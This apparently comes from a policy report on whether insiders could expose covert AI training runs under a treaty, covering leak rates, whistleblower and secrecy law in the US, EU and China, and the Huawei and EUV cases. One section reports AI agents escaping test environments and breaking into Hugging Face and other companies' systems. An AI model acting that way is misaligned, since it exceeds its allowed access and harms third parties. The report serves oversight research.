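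The first objections to Dragonfly came from inside Google. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had worked there for 14 years, was assigned to review the project's effect on privacy. He and a few colleagues wrote a report warning that Google would have to operate as part of China's system of policing and surveillance. Senior leaders met to discuss Dragonfly in June 2017, but nobody told Zunger about the meeting. He left that year for a job at a start-up, and has said he would probably have resigned in protest if he hadn't had that offer. Like Rotblat, he gave no public explanation when he left. He spoke on the record only in November 2018, after someone else had exposed the project.

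Whistleblowers often raise their concerns within the company before reporting them outside. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* cites figures from the American securities regulator showing that about 75 per cent of the people who received its whistleblower awards in 2021 had done so. An employer therefore often has a warning, and some time to identify and isolate the person likely to report.

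The Intercept published Google's plan in early August 2018, using documents marked confidential and a source who objected to companies helping governments oppress people. Google had already demonstrated the app to Chinese officials. The secrecy had mainly kept the company's own staff from learning about the project, and according to one employee, leaders most feared that opposition from colleagues would slow the work.

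Google responded by trying to cut off employees' access to documents about the project, The Intercept (2018) reported that week. Staff protested, and American politicians of both parties objected. A smaller disclosure later in August did the most damage. It revealed that Dragonfly's engineers had been collecting search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. Google's privacy team should have reviewed this but learned of it from the press. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018), the team confronted the executives in charge, Google stopped the engineers from using the data, and progress on Dragonfly halted.

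In mid-December, an executive told the remaining staff that they would move to other projects, according to a message obtained by The Intercept (2019). A Google vice president told the Senate on 16 July 2019 that Dragonfly had been "terminated" (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). The leak was effective largely because it informed people inside Google who had the authority to object. A leak could have the same effect at an AI company that hid a violation from its own compliance staff, but not in a state project whose overseers had approved the violation.

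### The disclosure rate that Dragonfly implies

If 300 people kept the secret for 1.3 years, one leak in 390 person-years gives a disclosure rate, p, of about 0.0026. The headcount is about right, since 0.35 per cent of 88,000 is 308. The duration is probably too short. It matches the first report, which dated the project to spring 2017, but the later and better-sourced account describes a group meeting in February 2017 and a secret that lasted more than 18 months. But the 300 did not all join on the first day, which reduces the number of person-years.

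| Assumption | Person-years per leak | p per year | Chance that a 300-person project is exposed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people for 1.3 years | 390 | 0.0026 | 79% |
| 300 people for 1.5 years | 450 | 0.0022 | 74% |
| Staff grew steadily to 300 over 1.5 years | 225 | 0.0044 | 93% |
| Nine similar projects of 450 person-years never leaked | 4,500 | 0.00022 | 12% |

The first three rows look very encouraging for societal verification, since all of them exceed 0.00116, the rate that would give a project of 300 an even chance of exposure within two years. But Dragonfly, like Grimes's three secrets, is in the sample only because it was exposed. One source said Beaumont ideally wanted most people to find out about Dragonfly on the day it launched. The last row shows how much a few projects that stayed secret until launch would change the result.

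Even without this bias, a single leak is very weak evidence. One leak after 450 person-years is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any p from about 0.00006 to 0.008. For a project of 300 people lasting two years, that range means a chance of exposure between 3 and 99 per cent.

Dragonfly gives better evidence about what happens after the first disclosure. By the end of November 2018, four people who had worked on the project had spoken to The Intercept, and three of them were still Google employees. Four people out of 300 in four months is a yearly rate of about 4 per cent, nearly twenty times the rate before the leak. The publicity probably made it easier to talk, although the original source may be one of the four and a reporter was now looking for sources. A verifier who receives one credible tip about a covert AI project should therefore contact other staff quickly,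 before the employer can frighten or move them.

Dragonfly's leak rate is too high to apply to a covert AI project, for two reasons. First, a state could imprison leakers, which is a stronger deterrent than the dismissal Google could threaten. Second, an engineer may work on an unlawful training run without knowing how large it is, whereas anyone who worked on Dragonfly's blacklists could see what was objectionable about them.

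### Equity and the Right to Warn

Frontier AI companies have had another means of keeping people quiet, because much of their employees' pay is in equity. OpenAI used to make departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

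In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were legal.

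The following month, OpenAI employees complained to the securities regulator. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) summarises their allegations that staff needed consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any whistleblower award. To bring AI safety within the regulator's remit, the employees argued that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments, an argument that would not apply to a company that had made no such commitments.

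An AI treaty could remove part of this difficulty. If Congress wrote a limit on training into American law, an engineer who reported a training run above it would be reporting a crime or at least an offence, and many existing protections would apply.

Fear of retaliation would remain. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers judge for themselves why the person was dismissed. Wilson and colleagues quote AI employees from an anonymous survey. One knew of no government channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. Another thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent problem, but would have preferred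 a proper channel.

### What the law protects in 2026

| Law | Status | Who is covered | Gaps that matter for a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees, with wider rights for those who manage serious safety risks | Contractors, disclosure to the public, lawful federal activity |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (United States) | Bill, still pending in November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | No legal force yet; reports go to the employer or the government |
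| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (European Union) | Joint application from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and relatives | Classified information, military and national security AI |

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Any employee may report a violation of law to the authorities, including a large developer's false public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law. But according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that danger must involve a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who knows only that a training run was too large would find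 it hard to show such a risk.

SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and inform the board every quarter. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. Other violations of the law can bring fines of up to $1 million. LawAI notes that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If Washington ordered a secret training run, an employee might not be able to report the danger as a catastrophic risk.

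The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, plus double back pay and legal costs. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

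Neither route had succeeded by the autumn. The Senate failed to open debate on the defence bill in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members were still trying to add export controls to it in November. Grassley tried in late September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

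California's rules may not last either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a federal package that would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with national ones. The package's original draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the result for employees would depend on which parts Congress adopted.

European law is broader in several respects. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors and relatives. Protecting relatives matters because, as LawAI observes, couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. The Directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. The EU's AI Act extends the Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But the Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act does not cover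 systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. European law would also be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract.

American law has another gap, specific to treaties. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets an employee disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or to federal, state or local officials. Wilson and colleagues stress that it does not protect disclosures to the press or to competitors. It does not protect disclosures to international inspectors either, and neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill is designed for reports to a foreign body. Unless the law implementing a treaty protected disclosures to the treaty's inspectors, an American engineer could safely report a violation only to the American government, which might be the party cheating.

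Legal remedies can also come too late, since a training run takes only months. Wilson and colleagues describe a retaliation complaint filed by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett, which the responsible agency took nearly four years to investigate. They add that Boeing's whistleblowers had each seen hazards but did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them individually.

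### How the incidents of July 2026 came to light

In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers during safety tests. The two cases with the clearest dates show how quickly outsiders learned about incidents that American AI companies would have preferred to avoid.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to 11–13 July. The attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a closed test environment. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

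Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three companies during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. The earliest breaches occurred in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

| Incident | First public disclosure by | Time from event | Company's own account |
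|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The victim | 3–5 days | OpenAI, 8–10 days after the attack |
| Breaches of three companies, from April | The company | 3–4 months for the earliest | The same announcement |

The victim made the first disclosure in one case and the developer in the other. Employees may have pressed for either announcement, but the public record does not depend on a whistleblower. The press added details about Modal after the main facts were public.

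These delays are weak evidence of how long a covert training run would stay secret. A company whose computers have been attacked has its own records and a strong reason to investigate, but a training run that exceeds a treaty limit has no such victim. The intrusions also were not deliberate policies that managers had ordered staff to hide. The Anthropic case is the closer comparison because the first news came from the developer, months later, though part of that time may have passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

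A stronger test would be a case in which an insider saw the danger of the Hugging Face attack beforehand. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether current law would have protected an insider who warned the government. California's SB 53 might not have required an incident report after the attack, since it covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### Who could tell that a training run broke a limit

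Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At this rate, 30,000 chips would reach the limit in about 96 days. Someone who knows the number of chips and the length of the run can therefore roughly estimate its total computation with simple arithmetic.

Training compute can also be estimated from the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and tokens (short pieces of text). As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token the model processes. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The two methods rely on different facts, which different employees are likely to know.

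| Role | What the person would normally see | What the person might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster operations | Number of chips, hours of use, breakdowns | Whether the chips served one run or several |
| Pretraining | Model size, amount of data, training schedule | Whether an earlier run should count towards the total |
| Data | Amount and kind of text prepared | Model size, and how often the run reuses the text |
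| Evaluation | What the finished model can do | How much computation went into it |
| Finance | Payments for chips, power and cloud services | What the computers were doing |

The best witnesses are the pretraining engineers, but there are few of them. Cluster staff could also notice a large run, but only if they knew that all the chips were working on the same model. A data engineer who prepared 17 trillion tokens could not tell whether they were for a run at the computing limit or for a smaller model that needed half as much computation. An evaluator might suspect from a model's abilities that training it took a great deal of computation, but better training methods could produce the same abilities with less.

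A violator could exploit these gaps by dividing the run. Managers could record 96 days of training on 30,000 chips as four 24-day runs, each for a separate model. Each run after the first would start from the model saved at the end of the previous one. Engineers who saw only one stage could honestly tell an inspector that it had used a quarter of the limit. Anyone who transferred the saved model between stages or designed the full schedule would know that the stages formed a single run.

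This would be awkward in an ordinary frontier company. Luan's account of the work implies that researchers need to know about one another's choices. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary of recollections by Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, the company ran almost entirely on the messaging service Slack in 2024 and 2025 and let staff start projects without asking much permission. Several teams built rival prototypes of its coding tool, Codex. In a company run that way, many people outside a project could come across it.

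He also says that about 17 people took Codex from its first lines of code to public launch in seven weeks. They built on an existing model and computing infrastructure, so the number does not apply to a full training run. But Codex shows that an important project can need so few people that managers could keep it within one private channel.

### Security against theft

Even companies that obey every rule have good reasons to restrict what their staff know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, examines how to protect the techniques that make AI systems better. From 2012 to 2023, these techniques halved the computation that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who steals them could save years of work. A company can lock away the file that holds a model's weights, but the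 techniques are not kept in one file, and a researcher can reveal one in conversation or leave it visible on a screen.

The report sets out five levels of security, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last, and lists 44 ways techniques can leak. It does not specify which level a company should choose. Its main principle is compartmentalisation, which reduces the number of people with complete knowledge and becomes stricter from the second level upwards. The third level adds formal data classification and programmes to detect insider threats. The highest two include isolated buildings, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

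Nearly all of this would also make violations harder to report. Programmes against insider threats typically look for staff who copy documents or open files unrelated to their work, and an engineer gathering proof of an oversized training run would do both. Travel limits remove the kind of opportunity that Pasechnik used in Paris. Compartmentalisation could also make exposure much less likely by reducing the number of people who understand the violation. At Dragonfly's rate of 0.0022, the chance of exposure within two years is 74 per cent if 300 people understand it and 12 per cent if only 30 do.

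The people who remain are also easier to identify from what they report, which was the danger for Chang in Taiwan. LawAI similarly says that a company in California that lets only a small group use its internal reporting channel may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report.

Strict security would no longer be a reliable sign of cheating, either, because a company that isolates its researchers to stop foreign spies looks much like one that isolates them to hide a violation when seen from outside. Foreign governments could hardly object to precautions they would want for their own laboratories.

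The conflict is partly avoidable, because a report can give the location of the chips, the dates and an estimate of the computation without revealing any of the techniques that RAND wants to protect. A company could let staff give those facts to the treaty's inspectors and exempt meetings with them from its monitoring, while still forbidding staff to discuss methods. It would have to do this before any violation, since an employer that had already decided to cheat would be unlikely to allow such reports.

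## Chinese secrecy law and the Huawei Pangu disclosure

In July 2025, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu AI models posted a long account on the code-sharing site GitHub. The author accused colleagues of taking other companies' models and presenting them as Huawei's own.

Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE as an open-source model on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), published on 4 July under the name HonestAGI, concluded that the model appeared to derive from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying that Pangu Pro was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

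The insider's account went further than the analysis. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's summary, the insider said that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken trained weights from competitors, first from Qwen 2.5 and then from DeepSeek-V3, a practice the insider called "shelling". Colleagues had told the insider that the team also tried to hide the traces of Qwen, partly by training on dirty data. Another team was struggling to train two large models from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and the insider resented the double standard. The insider also hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's for training.

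### What outsiders could check

Because Huawei had published the weights, outsiders could test the central allegation. HonestAGI measured how widely the numbers in each of a model's attention layers are spread, then compared the pattern across layers with another model's. Pangu Pro and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, whereas similar models usually reach no more than about 0.7. The analysis suggested that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means copying parts of a small model several times to make a larger one.

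zhangxinyue (2025), in the Chinese business site TMTPost, reports that Huawei also left a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in its code. Huawei said it had used other developers' open-source code according to the rules. That could explain the notice, since a company can reuse code without copying weights. It does not explain the correlation, but the correlation does not prove that Huawei copied weights, because models of similar design may have similar statistics and the usual ceiling of 0.7 depends on which models one compares.

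It was unclear who wrote the analysis. Its author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, cites it under six names. The analysis disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

The insider's account is the only evidence for its other claims, about DeepSeek's weights and the attempt to hide the copying. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed who the author was, whether Huawei identified them or what happened to them afterwards.

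The case still suggests that a Chinese AI insider will sometimes speak publicly, even about one of the country's most important technology companies. As with Google's Dragonfly, the insider came forward when the subject was already in the news. But the insider was exposing commercial misconduct. Someone who wants Chinese chips to succeed can accuse a Chinese company of cheating without feeling disloyal to China. That would be much harder if the government had ordered the work to get ahead of the United States.

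No one could have run HonestAGI's test on a covert model, because its weights would not be public. But if a treaty gave inspectors access to weights, similar tests could help them detect a long training run that managers had recorded as several short ones. The pattern that HonestAGI measured apparently survived further training on 15 trillion tokens, so inspectors might be able to tell that each supposedly separate model had started from the one before.

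### What counts as a secret in China

China's legislature revised its state secrets law in February 2024, and the new version took effect on 1 May. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines state secrets broadly, covering matters of defence, foreign affairs, the economy, and science and technology if a leak might harm national security or interests. The government's secrecy administration can add further categories. A secret training run ordered by the state would easily fall within this definition.

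NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts, shows that many of the law's duties fall on individuals. The other two laws in the table add duties to help the security services.

| Law | What it requires or forbids | Effect on a possible whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, Article 21 | Organisations must limit each secret to as few people as the work allows, by name where possible | Few people know, and investigators have a list of them |
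| State Secrets Law, Article 29 | Nobody may bring state secrets into private conversations or messages | Doubters cannot lawfully ask a friend for advice |
| State Secrets Law, Articles 45 and 46 | Staff in secret posts need approval to go abroad, and face limits on jobs and travel for a period after leaving | Resigning does not make it safe or easy to talk |
| State Secrets Law, Article 47 | Any citizen who discovers a leak must act to contain it and report it | Colleagues have a duty to inform on the whistleblower |
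| Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023 | Espionage includes illegally giving foreign organisations secrets, intelligence or other material related to national security | The information need not be a formal state secret |
| National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Citizens and organisations must support intelligence work and keep its secrets | Employers and colleagues must help when agents ask |

The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets" into the law. Article 64 defines these as matters that are not state secrets but whose disclosure would have some adverse effect, and leaves the details to separate rules. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a client alert from an American law firm, warns that officials could interpret this vague category broadly. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* interprets the revision as mostly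 not about increasing the risks for business.

The wording somewhat supports the narrower reading. Article 64 applies to information that "organs and units" produce or obtain in their work, and Article 7 uses that phrase for state bodies and institutions that handle state secrets. Article 64 would therefore probably not cover an ordinary AI start-up. It would cover a laboratory that took on a covert project for the government, but most of what the laboratory's staff knew would then be a state secret anyway. Work secrets are therefore a smaller problem for treaty verification than state secrets.

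The rules for people in secret posts matter more, because they narrow the pool of potential whistleblowers before any violation takes place. Article 43 requires employers to vet these staff, who must have good "political quality". For example, Nanchang Hangkong University's rules for such staff (*涉密人员保密管理规定*, 2018) require it to examine candidates' social relations and dealings with foreign organisations, and to reject anyone with permanent residence abroad. This vetting selects against people with friends in other countries, whom societal verification needs most.

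A 2018 case shows how the limits apply after someone leaves. A rocket researcher named Zhang left a state institute in Xi'an for a private company, where his salary reportedly rose from 120,000 yuan a year to a million. According to Xie (2021), in *涉密型雇员流动的法律规制*, the institute announced that Zhang held important state secrets and was subject to a two-year "declassification period". Xie, a labour-law scholar, objects that employers judge disputes to which they are a party, and that the employees got no compensation. The 2024 law now provides for compensation. A training run takes about three months, so an engineer who resigned in protest and had to wait two years might not be free to travel until the model had been in use for more than a year.

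### What a report to a treaty body would risk

Suppose a Chinese engineer tells foreign inspectors that a state laboratory has exceeded the limit on training compute. Under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's rules for investigating leaks (*泄密案件查处办法*), in force since 2018, a person leaks a state secret by letting it reach anyone not entitled to know it. Investigators do not have to show that the disclosure did any damage.

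Meeting the inspectors in Beijing would not help an insider, because Article 37 of the State Secrets Law treats the Chinese offices of foreign organisations the same as organisations abroad. Rotblat had hoped that monitoring offices inside each country would make reporting easier.

Under Article 111 of China's Criminal Law, illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, and ten years to life in especially serious cases. Article 113 allows the death penalty if the harm to the state is particularly grave. An engineer might argue that nobody had properly classified the training run, since the secrecy law requires a formal procedure for classification. But Article 53 of that law lets the secrecy administration decide, during the investigation, whether the information was secret. If the government had ordered the violation,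 one of its departments would therefore rule on the engineer's main defence.

If a company broke the limit without the government's knowledge, however, the facts might be only a trade secret, and Beijing might be glad to hear of them. The engineer would still be much safer telling Chinese officials than foreign inspectors, because illegally supplying trade secrets to foreign organisations has been a separate crime since 2021. Chinese law is most permissive when a whistleblower reports a company to the Chinese state, which is also when a treaty partner least needs the whistleblower.

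Nobody knows how far these penalties reduce reporting, but they could greatly lower the chance of exposure. At the illustrative disclosure rate of one in a thousand, a project of 300 people has about a 45 per cent chance of exposure within two years. If fear cuts the rate to one in ten thousand, the chance falls to about 6 per cent.

Article 34 requires network operators to stop the transmission of suspected secrets, keep the records and notify the authorities. A post on a Chinese platform would therefore be removed and leave evidence against its author. The Pangu author published on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. This made the disclosure harder for the Chinese authorities to remove, but Huawei could still have checked which employees knew the details.

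### Leaving the country

Most of the insiders who exposed earlier weapons programmes found someone to tell while abroad, and China has made foreign travel harder for AI researchers in each of the past two years. In March 2025 the American news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. According to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*, the authorities also advised AI executives not to visit the United States, out of concern about data leaks, stolen technology and foreign recruiters.

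The restrictions tightened after Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. In March 2026, while Chinese officials were investigating the purchase, they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by the Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC. The *Financial Times* reported that the ban applied to two of the company's founders. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

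By May, the government was requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, says officials choose people by their importance to the country, not simply by seniority or employer. China has long had such rules for nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but applying them to private firms was new. It is unclear how many people at these firms are covered.

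In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This closes off the kind of escape that Chang and his family made from Taiwan. A researcher who gets permission to attend a conference alone knows that the family left at home is still within the government's reach.

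A national regulation on leaving and entering China also took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation, contains three rules that bear on a potential whistleblower:

- Ministries may stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.
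- Citizens who commit offences abroad that harm national security may lose the right to leave again for between six months and three years after they return.
- Officials need not tell the person about a ban if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

How much these rules add is debatable. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stresses that officials may not ban people merely because of their occupation or employer, and that the first rule requires an actual violation. These are real limits on paper, but the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets ministries stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security, and the approvals that Bloomberg describes apply to people nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

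Song and Guan also advise companies to ask whether a conversation could amount to an export of controlled technology. They recommend checks before staff travel, with written records and clear limits on what each person may discuss. An engineer with no access to state secrets could still break export rules by explaining to an inspector how a model was trained. A report that left out methods would carry less risk.

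Travel limits also make it harder to detect a covert project by looking for researchers who go quiet. If hundreds of Chinese AI specialists stop attending foreign conferences because they cannot get permission, twenty who have joined a covert project no longer stand out. On the other hand, the restrictions could create resentment that makes people more willing to talk. Bloomberg's reports suggest that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, and those who leave will know less about Chinese laboratories' later work.

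### Whether a treaty could make reporting safer

The treaty could require China to exempt reports to the treaty body from its secrecy laws. The exemption could start from Article 4 of the State Secrets Law, which provides for the lawful disclosure of anything that laws or regulations require to be public. The legislature could also state that a report to the treaty's inspectors is neither a leak nor espionage. It would also have to change the Criminal Law and the Counter-Espionage Law, and release colleagues from their duty to report the whistleblower.

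Other countries could read the new law to check whether it covered these points, but they could not easily tell whether security officers would respect it. Rotblat's plan for Iraq had the same weakness. A cheating government could prosecute the informant for something else. The exemption would be more useful against violations that Beijing had not ordered, such as those by a company or a provincial government. It might also give people in the central government who opposed a violation an argument against it, since punishing an informant would be a second breach of the treaty.

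Foreign inspectors could also turn to people who have already left China. Most of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced were still at American institutions in 2025, where inspectors could speak to them. Few would have direct knowledge of a new secret project in China, though they might know that an old classmate had changed jobs or stopped answering messages. Many also have parents or siblings in China who can pass on news, but the authorities can put pressure on those relatives, which may persuade the researchers to stay out of the matter.

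History gives some support to the view that even strict secrecy does not prevent defections. The Soviet Union punished disclosure at least as harshly as China does, and Pasechnik and Alibek still left. In 1985 Yu Qiangsheng, an official in China's Ministry of State Security, defected to the United States and exposed a Chinese spy in the CIA. The CIA has also had sources in China more recently. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that the Chinese government had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them between 2010 and 2012.

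That report supports both sides, because a foreign service had recruited a substantial number of people despite the law, but China then dismantled much of the network within about two years. A treaty partner could reasonably hope to have some source inside the Chinese government but could not count on having one in the right laboratory during the months of a training run. These sources were also recruited agents rather than whistleblowers.

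### American secrecy law

The United States also punishes people who disclose classified work. Under the Espionage Act, giving defence information to someone not entitled to it can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence. Giving it to a foreign government or citizen, with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help another country, can bring a life sentence and in some cases death. An insider who reported to an international inspector could face these harsher penalties, because the inspector would usually be a foreign citizen. American courts have not let leakers defend themselves by arguing that the public needed to know. The government charged Edward Snowden under the Act in 2013, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

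If Washington classified a covert training run, an American engineer who told the treaty body would risk a long prison sentence, much as a Chinese engineer would. California's protections for AI whistleblowers and the proposed federal ones would not help. Staff with security clearances also have to report private foreign travel in advance.

The American engineer would still have more options than a Chinese one. A presidential order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of law, and staff with clearances may take complaints to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Those committees include members of a rival party, who have reasons to pursue a complaint. American newspapers can usually publish leaked secrets without being prosecuted, and engineers whose work is not classified can travel without asking permission. An insider in China has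 no independent legislature or press to turn to.

In a treaty between the United States and China, insiders would thus be more likely to expose American cheating than Chinese cheating. American negotiators would probably want more inspections or monitoring devices in China to compensate, and China would have to accept them in return for information about American violations that it may already get from American newspapers.

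## State-run laboratories: China's secret lithography project and American proposals

Secrecy laws apply most strictly to people who do secret work for the state, so a government that wanted to hide an AI project could gain a lot by hiring researchers away from companies to work in its own laboratory. China has recently done something similar with specialists in chip lithography, a field that one company dominates.

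The field is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, including those that train AI models. An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce ultraviolet light, which mirrors focus onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, at about $250 million each. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep them out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one there.

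### A prototype in Shenzhen

*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, December 2025) revealed that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had a working prototype of an EUV lithography machine. Former ASML engineers had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering their old employer's machines. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a usable chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

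One veteran of ASML received a generous signing bonus and, to his surprise, an identity card in a false name. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who also had aliases, which he was instructed to use. A second person confirmed that the false cards were meant to hide recruits' identities from other workers in the building. Nobody outside was supposed to know that the engineers were there or what they were making.

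Huawei coordinates the wider effort and keeps its teams apart, so each knows little about the others' work. Employees on its semiconductor teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week. Teams with more sensitive tasks also have limited access to phones.

Reuters gives no headcount for the core team. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines while a camera films each desk. The surrounding network of companies and research institutes involves thousands of engineers, many of whom may know only their own part of the project.

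The story relied on at least four unnamed people, two of whom knew about the prototype itself, and on patent filings, policy documents and auction listings. The reporters do not say how they found their sources, whether any of them worked in the laboratory, or why the sources talked. China had never promised not to build such a machine, so these people may have leaked a secret but were not reporting a violation. One of them said that China wanted the United States completely out of its supply chains, which sounds more like an explanation of the project than an objection to it.

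### Who could have noticed

The recruitment had left traces for about five years. In 2019 China began offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), which appear in government policy documents. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. People who receive such offers can warn others, but these two may have known little about the work they were being recruited for.

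Some of the specialists remained publicly visible. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, moved to an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 a partner institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website.

An outsider could conclude from all this that China was working hard on EUV, which was already well known, but not that it had a machine. In April 2025, the prototype was probably already running, but ASML's chief executive gave no sign of knowing about it and said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

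The project was harder to spot because many of its recruits were recently retired engineers born in China, who had the knowledge but faced fewer professional constraints. A retired engineer who stops attending conferences attracts no attention, and European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former staff. This cover would help an AI project less, because few frontier researchers are close to retirement.

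Governments may have known more than the public. The Dutch trade minister Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament that ASML had confidentially informed the foreign ministry about a Chinese former employee who had taken company information. In April 2025, Dutch intelligence warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. Neither statement mentions a prototype. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher who suggested a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. That criticism assumes the authorities had missed the project, but an intelligence service that had found it would have had good reasons to say nothing.

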